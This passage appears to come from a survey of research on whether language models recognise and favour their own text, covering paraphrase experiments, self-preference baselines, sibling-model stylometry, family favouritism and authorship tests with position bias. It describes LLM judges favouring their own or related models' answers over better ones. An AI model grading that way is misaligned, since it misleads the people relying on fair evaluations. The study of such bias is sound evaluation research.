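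### Who wrote a rewritten text?

Scoring a recognition test requires knowing who wrote each text, but it is unclear who counts as the author of a paraphrased one. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, compare the problem to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced the planks one by one. Some researchers treat paraphrasing as a way to disguise a text and still count the original writer as the author, while others use it to produce machine-written text and count the paraphraser as the author.

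Tripto and colleagues showed how much results depend on whether the original author or the paraphraser counts as the author. They trained classifiers to identify which of seven candidates, one human and six language models, wrote a text, and then had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts. The best classifier's score (where 1 is perfect) fell by 57%, from 0.77 to 0.33, when the original author counted as the right answer, but by only about 7% when ChatGPT did. Paraphrasing had moved the texts' style a long way towards ChatGPT's and changed their content much less.

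Some researchers conclude that who counts as the author of a paraphrased text depends on the task. In a plagiarism case the ideas matter most, so the original author should keep the credit. For detecting machine text, style matters most, so a heavily paraphrased text should be attributed to the paraphraser.

Self-recognition tests handle neither case well. If a judge rewords its rival's answer and then claims it as its own, the usual answer key marks the claim wrong, even though the judge chose the words. If asked which of two such answers it wrote, the judge could reasonably say "both". It therefore seems better to report how often the judge claims each of the four kinds of text than to give a single accuracy score, which depends on the experimenter's view of authorship.

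### Replacing two words

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with rewritten text. Mahbub and Feng tried to reduce self-preference by making it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Their main task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Each model picked one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge then saw two such answers, one of them its own, and chose the one it thought correct.

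The five judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded decisions that changed with the order. They also kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They call self-preference harmful when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is wrong. The three larger judges were especially prone to this. DeepSeek-V3, for example, picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although its answer was correct in 66% of them.

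In a separate prompt, the judges had to say which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63 across more than 6,600 decisions. Mahbub and Feng read this as support for Panickssery and colleagues' idea that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

 

However, such a correlation can easily arise without any recognition. The judge already chose the wrong option when it answered the question itself. If it still rates that option as correct, it will pick it when asked which answer is correct, and probably also when asked which answer it wrote. A judge that based both choices only on which answer it rated as correct would produce a perfect correlation.

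In the first intervention, Llama 3.3 70B replaced only two words in the judge's answer with synonyms and left the rival's answer unchanged. Mahbub and Feng chose this model as a neutral third party, although three of the five judges are also Llama models. In the harmful cases, the judges then picked their own wrong answers less often. They also recognised their answers less often, with the largest drops among the stronger judges. Four additional judges showed the same pattern, but the changes were small.

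| Judge | Right in harmful cases, before | Right in harmful cases, after | Recognition, before | Recognition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Mistral Small's results fit the recognition theory badly. It identified its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it favoured its own wrong answer in 73% of the harmful cases. Substituting synonyms also helped it the most, although its recognition rate was already too low to fall much. Recognition cannot explain why Mistral favoured its own text, unless it recognises that text in some way that its answers don't reveal.

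Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had also made the answers worse. Thirty paid annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality, and a comparison by OpenAI's o3 model gave a similar result. The synonyms also affected the judges' verdicts more when the edited answer was the judge's own than when both answers came from other models.

These checks make it unlikely that a loss of quality explains the result, but familiar wording still could. A judge is likely to assign a lower probability to a synonym substituted into its own text than another model would. That could weaken its preference for the text without the judge identifying who wrote it.

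Mahbub and Feng also had a third model, from the Qwen family, do a fuller rewrite of Python programs. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, each compared with six other models. The Qwen model rewrote the judge's incorrect program in a different coding style, and the experimenters checked that the new version gave the same output. Recognition fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, rose in two and stayed the same in three. The judges' accuracy rose in eight comparisons and never fell.

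The two changes did not always go together. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score stayed at about 14%. The percentages seem to come from a few dozen programs at most, so no single comparison deserves much weight. Still, if the rewrite reduced self-preference by reducing recognition, we would expect the recognition score to have fallen as accuracy rose.

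### Giving both answers the judge's wording

If swapping in two synonyms helps a little, removing all differences in style should help a lot. Mahbub and Feng therefore had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's wording. A judge that relied only on style should then have done no better than chance at picking out its own answer.

Instead, both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, without style as a cue, the judges relied on what the answers claimed and chose the ones they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief".

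Removing a cue can raise a judge's score if the judge also has a more reliable cue to use. Suppose a judge relies on style in half of the pairs, where it is right 60% of the time, and on content in the other half, where it is right 90% of the time. It scores 75% overall. If style no longer distinguishes the answers and the judge relies on content in every pair, it scores 90%.

Content is an unusually strong cue here because the experimenters always paired a correct answer with a wrong one. The two answers therefore named different options, one of which the judge had chosen earlier. The judge could reason "I would have answered B, so the answer with B is mine", which would be a kind of self-knowledge. It could also pick B because it considers B correct, whatever it was asked. Both methods would give the same results in this experiment, but a judge using the second would just as readily claim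 a stranger's answer that said B.

The paraphrase may also have made the rival's answer worse. The human annotators compared answers with and without synonym substitutions, so their comparison doesn't show whether a weaker judge garbled a good argument when rewording it.

Mahbub and Feng then swapped the reasons to test style against belief. They showed each judge its own wrong option with the rival's reason, and the rival's correct option with the judge's own reason. This was the closest they came to the mixed texts in the four-way design. The three stronger judges now leaned more towards the correct option, which came with their own reasoning, while the two weaker judges leaned more towards their original wrong option, which came with the rival's.

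Mahbub and Feng take the first result as a sign that strong judges recognise their own writing and favour it even over their own beliefs. But a reason has content as well as wording, and strong models probably write better reasons than most of their rivals, while weak models write worse ones. A simple preference for the better argument would therefore also explain how both groups behaved. The judges also had to say which answer was correct, so the experiment measured preference, not recognition.

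### Do judges favour their own mistakes over other models' mistakes?

A more basic problem is that the harmful cases consist entirely of questions the judge got wrong. A judge that cannot answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and will often pick a wrong one regardless of who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to measure this. They took the questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The correct answer that it competed against stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference

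Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer),

averaged over the questions. If several other models had also failed a question, they used the average for those models. The comparison is therefore between authors, with no paraphrasing involved.

They applied this to three of Mahbub and Feng's five judges, using the same reading questions. The middle column below is calculated from the other two by subtraction.

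| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |

The two small judges favoured other models' mistakes over their own, perhaps because stronger models had written some of those mistakes. Scout favoured its own by a statistically significant margin, but that margin is less than a fifth of the original figure.

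This changes the earlier conclusion less than the paper's title might suggest. Mahbub and Feng had already traced harmful self-preference to the larger judges, and Scout, the only one of these that Roytburg and colleagues retested, still shows some. Nobody has yet applied the baseline to DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges on this task. Roytburg and colleagues also give no separate results for answers with synonyms or paraphrases, so the earlier finding about the effect of rewriting is unchanged. But there is now less self-preference to explain, because when a judge picks its own wrong answer a third of the time, that mostly reflects how hard the question was.

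The same holds across their other experiments, which reproduced four earlier studies with 37,448 comparisons. The baseline accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and around half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. For GPT-4 on the CNN summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, self-preference fell from 49.2% to −17.8%. But the replacement summaries in that test came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better.

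The baseline does not fully remove the effect of shared belief either. Each question has three wrong options, so the other model may have chosen a different one from the judge. Scout might then favour its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct.

Roytburg and colleagues dealt with this in a check on mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions. They kept only replacement responses that reached the same wrong answer as the judge's own, so that only the reasoning differed. Eight of the eleven judges then showed no preference for their own version. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own by 13.5 percentage points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9.

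For these three large judges, agreement with the final answer can't be the whole explanation. They responded to something in the reasoning or its wording, which could be familiarity, quality or recognition. Asking the same judges which of the two versions they wrote would be a much better test of recognition than the harmful cases on QuALITY, because an answer that both models would give doesn't help identify its author.

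### Finding another model's edit

In all of these tests the judge compares whole answers. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues instead had one model write a story and another alter part of it, then asked the first model to find the altered part. The mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal and watch whether it uses its reflection to inspect the mark, inspired this design.

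Across six models and 36,000 stories, the judges consistently did better than chance. The margin depended heavily on the pair of models, and one model could be good at finding another's edits while the other was poor at finding the first's. Longer stories made the task harder, and the judges had the most trouble with edits near the beginning or the end.

This design avoids some of the problems with paraphrase, because the judge does not have to decide which answer is correct, and most of the story is its own in both content and wording. But the judge can succeed without knowing that the story is its own, since an edit may break the rhythm of a passage or contradict the plot, which any careful reader might notice. The judge's trouble with early and late edits fits this explanation, because a change to the first or last sentence can clash with text on only one side.

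Researchers can test whether a model is better at spotting edits to its own stories by giving the same altered stories to models that wrote neither the stories nor the edits. If those models find the edits as often as the original author does, the author is only detecting a difference in style. If the author does better than equally capable models, it has some advantage with its own text, but this could still come from familiar wording rather than from knowing that it wrote the stories.

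## Can a model tell itself from its siblings and earlier versions?

Paraphrasing removes cues by altering the text. An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and choose a comparison model that writes almost the same way as the judge. The closest matches are the judge's siblings and earlier versions.

Besides sharing training data, models from one family usually go through similar post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant with a characteristic manner. Some developers also train a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Developers publish little about what sibling models share, so outsiders often don't know how much any two have in common.

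A sibling comparison controls for machine prose and family style, but differences in length and quality can remain.

### How different are siblings' texts?

A judge's score of 50% against a sibling is hard to interpret unless we know how much the two models' texts differ. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from 19 models in eight families. They trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which model wrote each answer, using the answer's length, layout, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary, plus a numerical summary of its meaning. They trained it on answers to about 80% of the prompts and tested it on answers to the rest.

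The classifier was right 81% of the time when choosing among eight models, each from a different family, where guessing would score 12.5%. Related models were much harder to tell apart. Each row in the table below is a choice between two models, so guessing would score 50%. To strip an answer, the researchers cut words from both ends (15 from each end of most answers) and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o mini reworded the whole answer.

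| Pair | Original text | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 63.8 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 65.5 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 66.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 68.2 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 59.3 |
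| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 70.7 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled student | 74.3 | 71.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B and its distilled student | 76.9 | 68.4 | 71.9 | 62.8 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its distilled student | 99.7 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 83.1 |

The hardest pair to tell apart was Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, two sizes of the same release. Llama 4 Maverick, from a later generation, was somewhat easier to separate from the older models, so a model may be easier to tell from an earlier version than from a sibling released at the same time. With about 1,600 answers per pair, chance alone would rarely produce a score above 53%, so even the lowest scores in the table probably reflect a real but very small difference.

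The classifier's scores on unaltered text varied widely across the other families. It scored 62% on the 8B and 14B sizes of Qwen3, 67% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and a later update of it, and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. It scored 79% on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 83% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% on two versions of Mistral Small. So if a judge can't tell its own text from its sibling's, the task may have been nearly impossible or fairly easy, depending on the family.

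Distillation did not make models especially hard to separate. All three students in the table were easier to tell from their teachers than any two Llama siblings were from each other. The Mistral student is a special case. Features such as length, layout and repetition were enough to identify it 99% of the time, and 98% after stripping, so it must have differed from its teacher in something crude, such as answer length or repetition. A judge could tell the two apart without detailed knowledge of its own style.

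How easily models can be told apart also depends on the task. In a separate test with the eight unrelated models, the classifier identified the author of 95% of the answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of answers that combined several supplied notes. Rewriting and combining notes leave a writer few choices, as does summarising news, the usual task in self-recognition tests. Modarres and colleagues did not break down the sibling results by task, but siblings are probably also harder to tell apart on such texts, since even unrelated models are.

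They also tested much smaller differences than those between siblings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable update to a model's existing weights. They then scaled the update to seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. Using vocabulary alone, the classifier told the altered versions from the original 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over the strengths. But it scored only about 52% at telling one strength of the Llama update from the next. So if "self" means an exact set of weights, a model's text can be almost indistinguishable from that of another model with slightly different weights.

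### The ceiling on any judge's score

The differences between two models' texts limit how well any judge can do. Let P(x) be the probability that the judge would write text x in answer to a prompt, and Q(x) the probability that its sibling would. If half the texts come from each model and the judge sees one at a time, the highest possible accuracy is

½ + ¼ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible text. When the two models write identically, the sum is zero and the ceiling is 50%. Nobody can calculate this sum for real models, but the ceiling must be at least as high as the score of any classifier. For the two sizes of Llama 3.1 it is therefore at least about 62% on these prompts, and a better classifier might show that it is higher.

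The ceiling on accuracy is higher in a paired test because the judge sees both models' answers to the same prompt. If the evidence in each text is normally distributed, a ceiling of 62% on single texts corresponds to about 67% on pairs, and 71% to about 78%. A judge's score is meaningful only when compared with the ceiling. For example, 58% against a sibling is good if the ceiling is 62%, but poor if it is 90%.

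To reach the ceiling, a judge needs information about how its sibling writes as well as how it writes itself. Suppose it opens 60% of its answers with a question and its sibling opens 90% that way. An answer that opens with a question is then more likely to be the sibling's, so the best rule is to claim only the answers that open differently, which is right 65% of the time. A judge with accurate information about only its own habits would claim the answers that open with a question, because it usually opens that way, and would be right 35% of the time.

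The classifier learned that difference from more than a thousand labelled answers by each pair of models. A judge in a self-recognition test usually gets no examples, and it may never have seen its sibling's writing. A newer model might have an advantage over its predecessor, because its training data may include text from the web that the predecessor wrote. The older model cannot have trained on its successor's text. The classifier's success shows that the text contains enough information to identify its author, but it doesn't show that either model uses that information.

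Unlike the classifier, a judge can use its own word probabilities. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the drop in a model's uncertainty when it reads its own text is greater in larger models. The drop was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but at about 70 billion it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token, which cuts the effective number of choices for the next token by 10% to 33%. However, they compared models from different families, and a signal that distinguishes Llama from Qwen may be too coarse to distinguish two Llama models.

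### Can models at least tell that their own text is machine-written?

The largest study of models judging their own and their relatives' text, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), asked them whether a human or a large language model had written each text, not whether they had written it themselves. It used 15 models from three generations: 2023 to early 2024, 2024–25, and 2026. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, in plain prose without headings or lists. Every model then judged all 15,000 texts and 1,000 human ones, which produced 233,428 usable answers.

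A judge that recognises a text as its own also knows that the text is machine-written, so self-recognition should make it better at identifying its own text as machine-written than other models' text. But a judge can also answer every question correctly without recognising any text as its own, because "machine" is also the right answer for text from the other 14 models.

None of the 15 judges was most accurate on its own text. Yuan and colleagues also compared each judge's accuracy on its own text with its average on other models of the same generation. Four judges did significantly better on their own: MiMo V2.5 Pro (by 5.9 percentage points), Llama 3.3 70B (3.0), Qwen3.6 Max (1.9) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.9). Three did significantly worse: DeepSeek V3 (by 8.2 points), GLM-5.1 (5.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.1). The other eight showed no clear difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that judges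 have no systematic advantage on their own text, whereas a smaller study by Ji and colleagues (2025) had reported such an advantage across six models.

The data also include an older and a newer model from each of four families. The table gives each judge's accuracy on a pool of texts, half by the named model and half by humans.

| Older and newer model | Older judge, own text | Older judge, newer model's text | Newer judge, older model's text | Newer judge, own text |
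|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro | 52.9 | 56.5 | 88.4 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4 32B and GLM-5.1 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 85.3 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3.6 Max | 48.2 | 47.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 |

Both DeepSeek models and both GLM models were better at detecting their relative's text than their own. Because every pool contains the same human texts, a one-point difference in accuracy between pools means a difference of about two points in the share of machine texts the judge caught. The reported scores imply that DeepSeek V4 labelled about 86% of V3's texts as machine-written, but only about 67% of its own. GPT-4o did better on its own text than on GPT-5.5's, but even better on text from the much older GPT-3.5, where it scored 76.6%.

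These patterns probably depend more on how easy each model's text is to detect than on whether the models are related. MiMo, an unrelated model from Xiaomi, also did better on DeepSeek V3's text than on V4's (88.7% against 81.5%). GPT-4o, like GLM-4, did better on GLM-5.1's text than on GLM-4's.

Several judges were unlikely to show a large advantage on their own text, even if they could recognise it. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 called almost everything human, while five of the 2026 models averaged more than 96% and had little room to do better. The results for judges in between are more informative. DeepSeek V3 labelled about half of its own texts as human, so it either didn't recognise them or didn't use that knowledge when asked whether a human or a machine had written them.

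### Why do judges favour their relatives?

Models do treat relatives differently when they rate answers. To show this, researchers have to rule out that the relatives simply wrote better answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings for this. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual correctness. The same nine models also scored the answers, in November 2024. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

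judge's score = δ + β · (human score) + γ · (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ · (1 if it is a relative's).

The first two terms describe how lenient the judge is and how closely it follows the human ratings. The remaining terms are γ, the extra credit the judge gives itself, and λ, the extra credit it gives other models in its family. The full version also allows for differences between the six qualities.

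The Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Accounting for length hardly changed these results. Developers have since replaced all nine models.

The method depends on the human ratings being a good measure of quality, and these annotators did not agree very well. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect, although this measure tends to be low when most answers get similar ratings, as they did here. If the annotators missed some merit that GPT models share and GPT judges detect, its effect would appear in the regression as family bias. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families, which makes this error less likely.

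Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for quality by comparing different judges on the same answers. Their judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments, and none rated its own output. If P(j, f) is the share of comparisons that judge j awards to family f, with ties counting as half, the family bias is

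P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the three judges from other families.

Yi's answers won 49.7% of their comparisons when Yi was the judge, and 42.1% on average when the other three models were. The quality of the answers can't explain this 7.6-point gap, because all four judges evaluated the same ones. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama.

The more obvious method, comparing how a judge rates its own family with how it rates the others, confuses bias with answer quality. By that measure Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. As a further check on quality, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their regression for the answers that had them, and the family effect did not shrink.

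The Llama figure may overstate the Llama judge's bias towards its own family. Each comparison shares out one point, so a judge that gives more to its own family gives less to the others. Suppose that the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges each add 6.5 points to their own family's share and take them equally from the other three families. Llama's answers then lose about 2.2 points with each of these judges, so a neutral Llama judge would appear to have a bias of 2.2 points. The measured bias of 3.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.0) is not clearly larger than that. A neutral Llama judge would also fit with Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found no family bias in Llama 3.

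A judge could favour text from its own model family without recognising it. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. Text from the judge's own family was more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for text from other families. Adding this difference to their regression reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so a smaller family effect remained. They warn that the 61% is not the share of the effect caused by predictability, because the same training could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred by it.

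Shared standards could produce favouritism too. If post-training teaches two siblings that a good answer begins with a direct reply and ends with a caveat, each will rate the other's answers highly for doing so, even without guessing which model wrote them. Siblings may also share mistaken beliefs, and then neither will mark the other down for them.

The favouritism extends to related models, which is some evidence against exact self-recognition as its cause. Recognising its own answers could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them higher, but not why it also raised Claude 2's scores. Something the family shares would explain both more simply, although a judge could recognise its own text and also favour its family's style.

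### Which siblings have faced a direct authorship test?

A few experiments have directly tested whether models can tell their own text from a relative's, mostly because the models chosen happened to include relatives. Panickssery and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's confidence that it had written a BBC summary was barely higher for its own summaries. Ackerman and Panickssery compared Llama 3 8B with older Llama 2 models, but once the texts were equally long, Llama 3 8B could no longer tell its own from those of other chat models. Davidson and colleagues included siblings from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families in many pairwise comparisons.

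The list of names that Bai and colleagues gave their judges also included siblings. To choose correctly among them, a model must know its exact name as well as its style, and its training data may predate its name. GPT-5 sometimes assumed that "gpt-5" was an invented model. A model can even get its family name wrong, as when GLM calls itself Claude. Failure to choose the right sibling from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot tell its own text from a sibling's.

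None of these experimenters matched sibling models' texts for both length and quality and also measured how easily those texts could be told apart. Without that measurement, GPT-4's near-failure against GPT-3.5 could mean either that it lacked self-knowledge or that one-sentence summaries contained too little evidence to distinguish the two models. The experimenters also did not test distilled students against their teachers or lightly fine-tuned copies against their originals. They did not test both members of a modern pair on the same texts, which would show whether a newer model recognises its predecessor's style better than the predecessor recognises the newer model's.

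Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, would be good pairs to start with. The classifier separated each pair about 80% of the time, so if a judge scored 50%, a lack of evidence in the text would not explain it. Modarres and colleagues plan to release their models' answers, which would supply 799 pairs of texts for each comparison. That is enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from chance about four times out of five.

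## Why do models pick the strongest answer instead of their own?

In 2024, Davidson and colleagues tested whether ten chat models could pick out their own answers from those of the other nine. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given both models 50%, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the two answers apart, but it usually picked Opus's as its own.

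### Security questions for models

The test is modelled on the security questions a bank might use to check a caller's identity. Davidson and colleagues had each model write 500 questions whose answers were meant to help it distinguish another copy of itself from a different model. They removed duplicates, sampled 300 questions from each model and had all ten models answer them. The models were not told what the questions were for, and a model answering its own question had no record of having written it. Each model answered once without a length limit, once in at most 250 words and once in at most 100.

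The ten models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Cohere's Command R+. All are now old.

The experimenters deleted every answer that named a model or its developer, such as Claude or Anthropic, because the name could reveal which model wrote it. They kept only questions for which all ten models still had an answer, which left 50 to 200 questions from each model. They then showed a judge model a question with two, three or five answers, one of which was its own, and asked it to pick the one it had most likely written. They showed pairs of answers in both possible orders, and for sets of three or five they sampled 30 random orders per question. Each judge made more than 45,000 choices.

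Many of the questions asked for something arbitrary, such as inventing a creature with three unusual powers. Others tested a skill, such as Gemini's question about how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The correct number is three, and only GPT-4 gave it. Five models answered four, Opus and Mixtral answered five, Command R+ six and Haiku eight. To recognise its own answer, Haiku would need to identify eight as the count it would give. A judge that works out the correct number and picks the answer containing it as its own will always choose GPT-4's.

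The judges did no better on questions they had written than on questions from other models. There was no sign that they could write questions that would bring out the peculiarities of their own answers.

### Comparing choices among two, three and five answers

To compare the three kinds of test, Davidson and colleagues used the scoring model described at the start, in which X is the average lead of the judge's own answer over any other. With only two answers, the formula becomes simple. The difference between the two scores follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation √2, and the judge is right whenever that difference is positive. Its accuracy is therefore

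P(correct) = Φ(X / √2).

If X is 1, this is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The same judge scores lower with three or five answers, because each extra answer could be rated highly by chance.

Rescaling converts the score back to X. A judge that finds its own answer among five 40% of the time has an X of about 0.71, which corresponds to a score of 69% with two answers. It is therefore better than a judge that scores 60% with two answers, which would score only about 29% with five.

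For most of the ten judges, the three rescaled scores were close together, so the model fits reasonably well. It fits badly when a judge has favourites among the other authors. For example, a judge might rank answers by quality and write middling answers itself, which always beat those of half its rivals and always lose to those of the other half. It would be right 50% of the time with two answers, 25% with three, because both rivals must be weaker, and about 6% with five. Rescaling these scores would give three different estimates of the same judge's ability.

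GPT-4 and Mixtral, whose answers were middling in this sense, had lower rescaled scores with three and five answers than with two, as this explanation predicts. But Opus and Llama 3 70B had higher scores, which it does not predict. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the number and length of the answers affected the judges in other ways.

### Which answers did the judges claim?

The table covers paired tests with answers of at most 100 words. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the judge's nine rivals. The last column shows how often the rivals claimed this model's answer as theirs when choosing between it and their own.

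| Model | Claims its own answer | Prefers its own answer | Claims its own answer, unrelated questions | Rivals claim its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73 | 70 | 59 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70 | 74 | 63 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 63 | 48 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52 | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 47 | 51 | 46 | 45 |
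| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43 | 49 | 48 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 43 | 48 | 36 |
| Command R+ | 38 | 32 | 42 | 34 |

The models that most often picked their own answers as theirs also wrote the answers that other models most often picked as their own. A judge that could recognise its own writing even slightly, and had no other preference, would score at least 50% against every rival. But in 27 of the 90 pairings, the judge scored below 45%. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the judges picked the answer they thought was best, and largely agreed on which models wrote the best answers.

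When a judge consistently favoured one answer over another in paired tests, it almost always favoured the same one when a third answer was present. Across the ten judges, there were 985 such agreements and only 18 reversals, so the choices were not random.

If two judges share a ranking, they should choose the same answer from each pair. Whenever one picks its own answer, the other fails to pick its own, so their scores should add up to 100%. The average score over all pairings was 52.9%, or 52.0% with the 250-word limit, so the two judges' scores add up to slightly more than 100% on average. In an extreme case, Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose Opus's answer only 70% of the time, which gave GPT-3.5 a score of 30%.

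That surplus could be a sign of self-recognition, but GPT-3.5 may also just be a less consistent judge. If it ranked answers exactly as Opus does but guessed in half of the pairs, it would choose Opus's answer 69% of the time and its own 31%, which is almost what it did. Strong models tend to be better at both writing and judging, so a surplus can arise even if no model recognises its own text.

The results are less consistent for models from the same family. With no length limit, GPT-4 chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 66% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own over GPT-4's 41% of the time. Llama 3 70B scored 57% against Llama 3 8B, which scored 49% against the larger model. Both pairs fit the idea that models pick the stronger answer as their own. But Opus scored only 50% against Sonnet and against Haiku, although it was the strongest of the three.

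Opus scored higher against the other two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, when the answers were short. It scored 63% against Sonnet and 59% against Haiku with a 100-word limit, and 55% and 56% with a 250-word limit. Its 50% score on unrestricted answers was therefore not a fixed limit on what it could tell apart. Similar writing doesn't explain that score either, because Opus's answers were unlike those of the other two models.

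### Position bias

Some scores near 50% show very little about whether a judge can recognise its own answers, because the judge chose mostly by position. With answers of at most 100 words, Haiku picked the second answer in 92% of its pairs. Its own answer came first in half of all its pairs, so even if it had been right every time it picked the first answer, it could have scored at most 58%, and it scored 52%. Llama 3 8B picked the first answer 87% of the time at the same limit. With a 250-word limit, it did so 95% of the time, so it could have scored at most 55%.

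Davidson and colleagues add position to their scoring model as a bonus β for whichever answer is in the judge's favoured place. If A is in that place, and the two answers have average scores μA and μB, then

P(judge picks A) = Φ((μA − μB + β) / √2).

Suppose a judge's own answer scores 0.5 higher than its rival's on average. With no position bias, the judge picks its own answer 64% of the time. With a position bias β of 2, it picks its own answer 96% of the time when that answer is in the favoured place and 14% of the time when it is not, an average of 55%. Showing the judge both orders stops the bias from helping either author, but the judge is still less accurate than it would be without the bias.

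Position bias also changes with the set-up. Gemini showed almost none when it chose between two answers of up to 100 words, but with three it picked the last one 64% of the time. Haiku, which favoured the second of two answers, picked the middle of three 68% of the time and almost never picked the first. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in models that grade answers, also found that position bias grows with the number of candidates. Longer answers strengthened the bias too in the authorship tests. An experimenter therefore can't measure a judge's bias in one set-up and use that figure to correct the results in all the others.

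A judge's choice is more informative when it goes against the judge's position bias, because the difference between the answers must have been large enough to overcome that bias. Opus usually preferred the last answer. On 100-word pairs, it was right 76% of the time when it picked the first answer and 66% when it picked the second.

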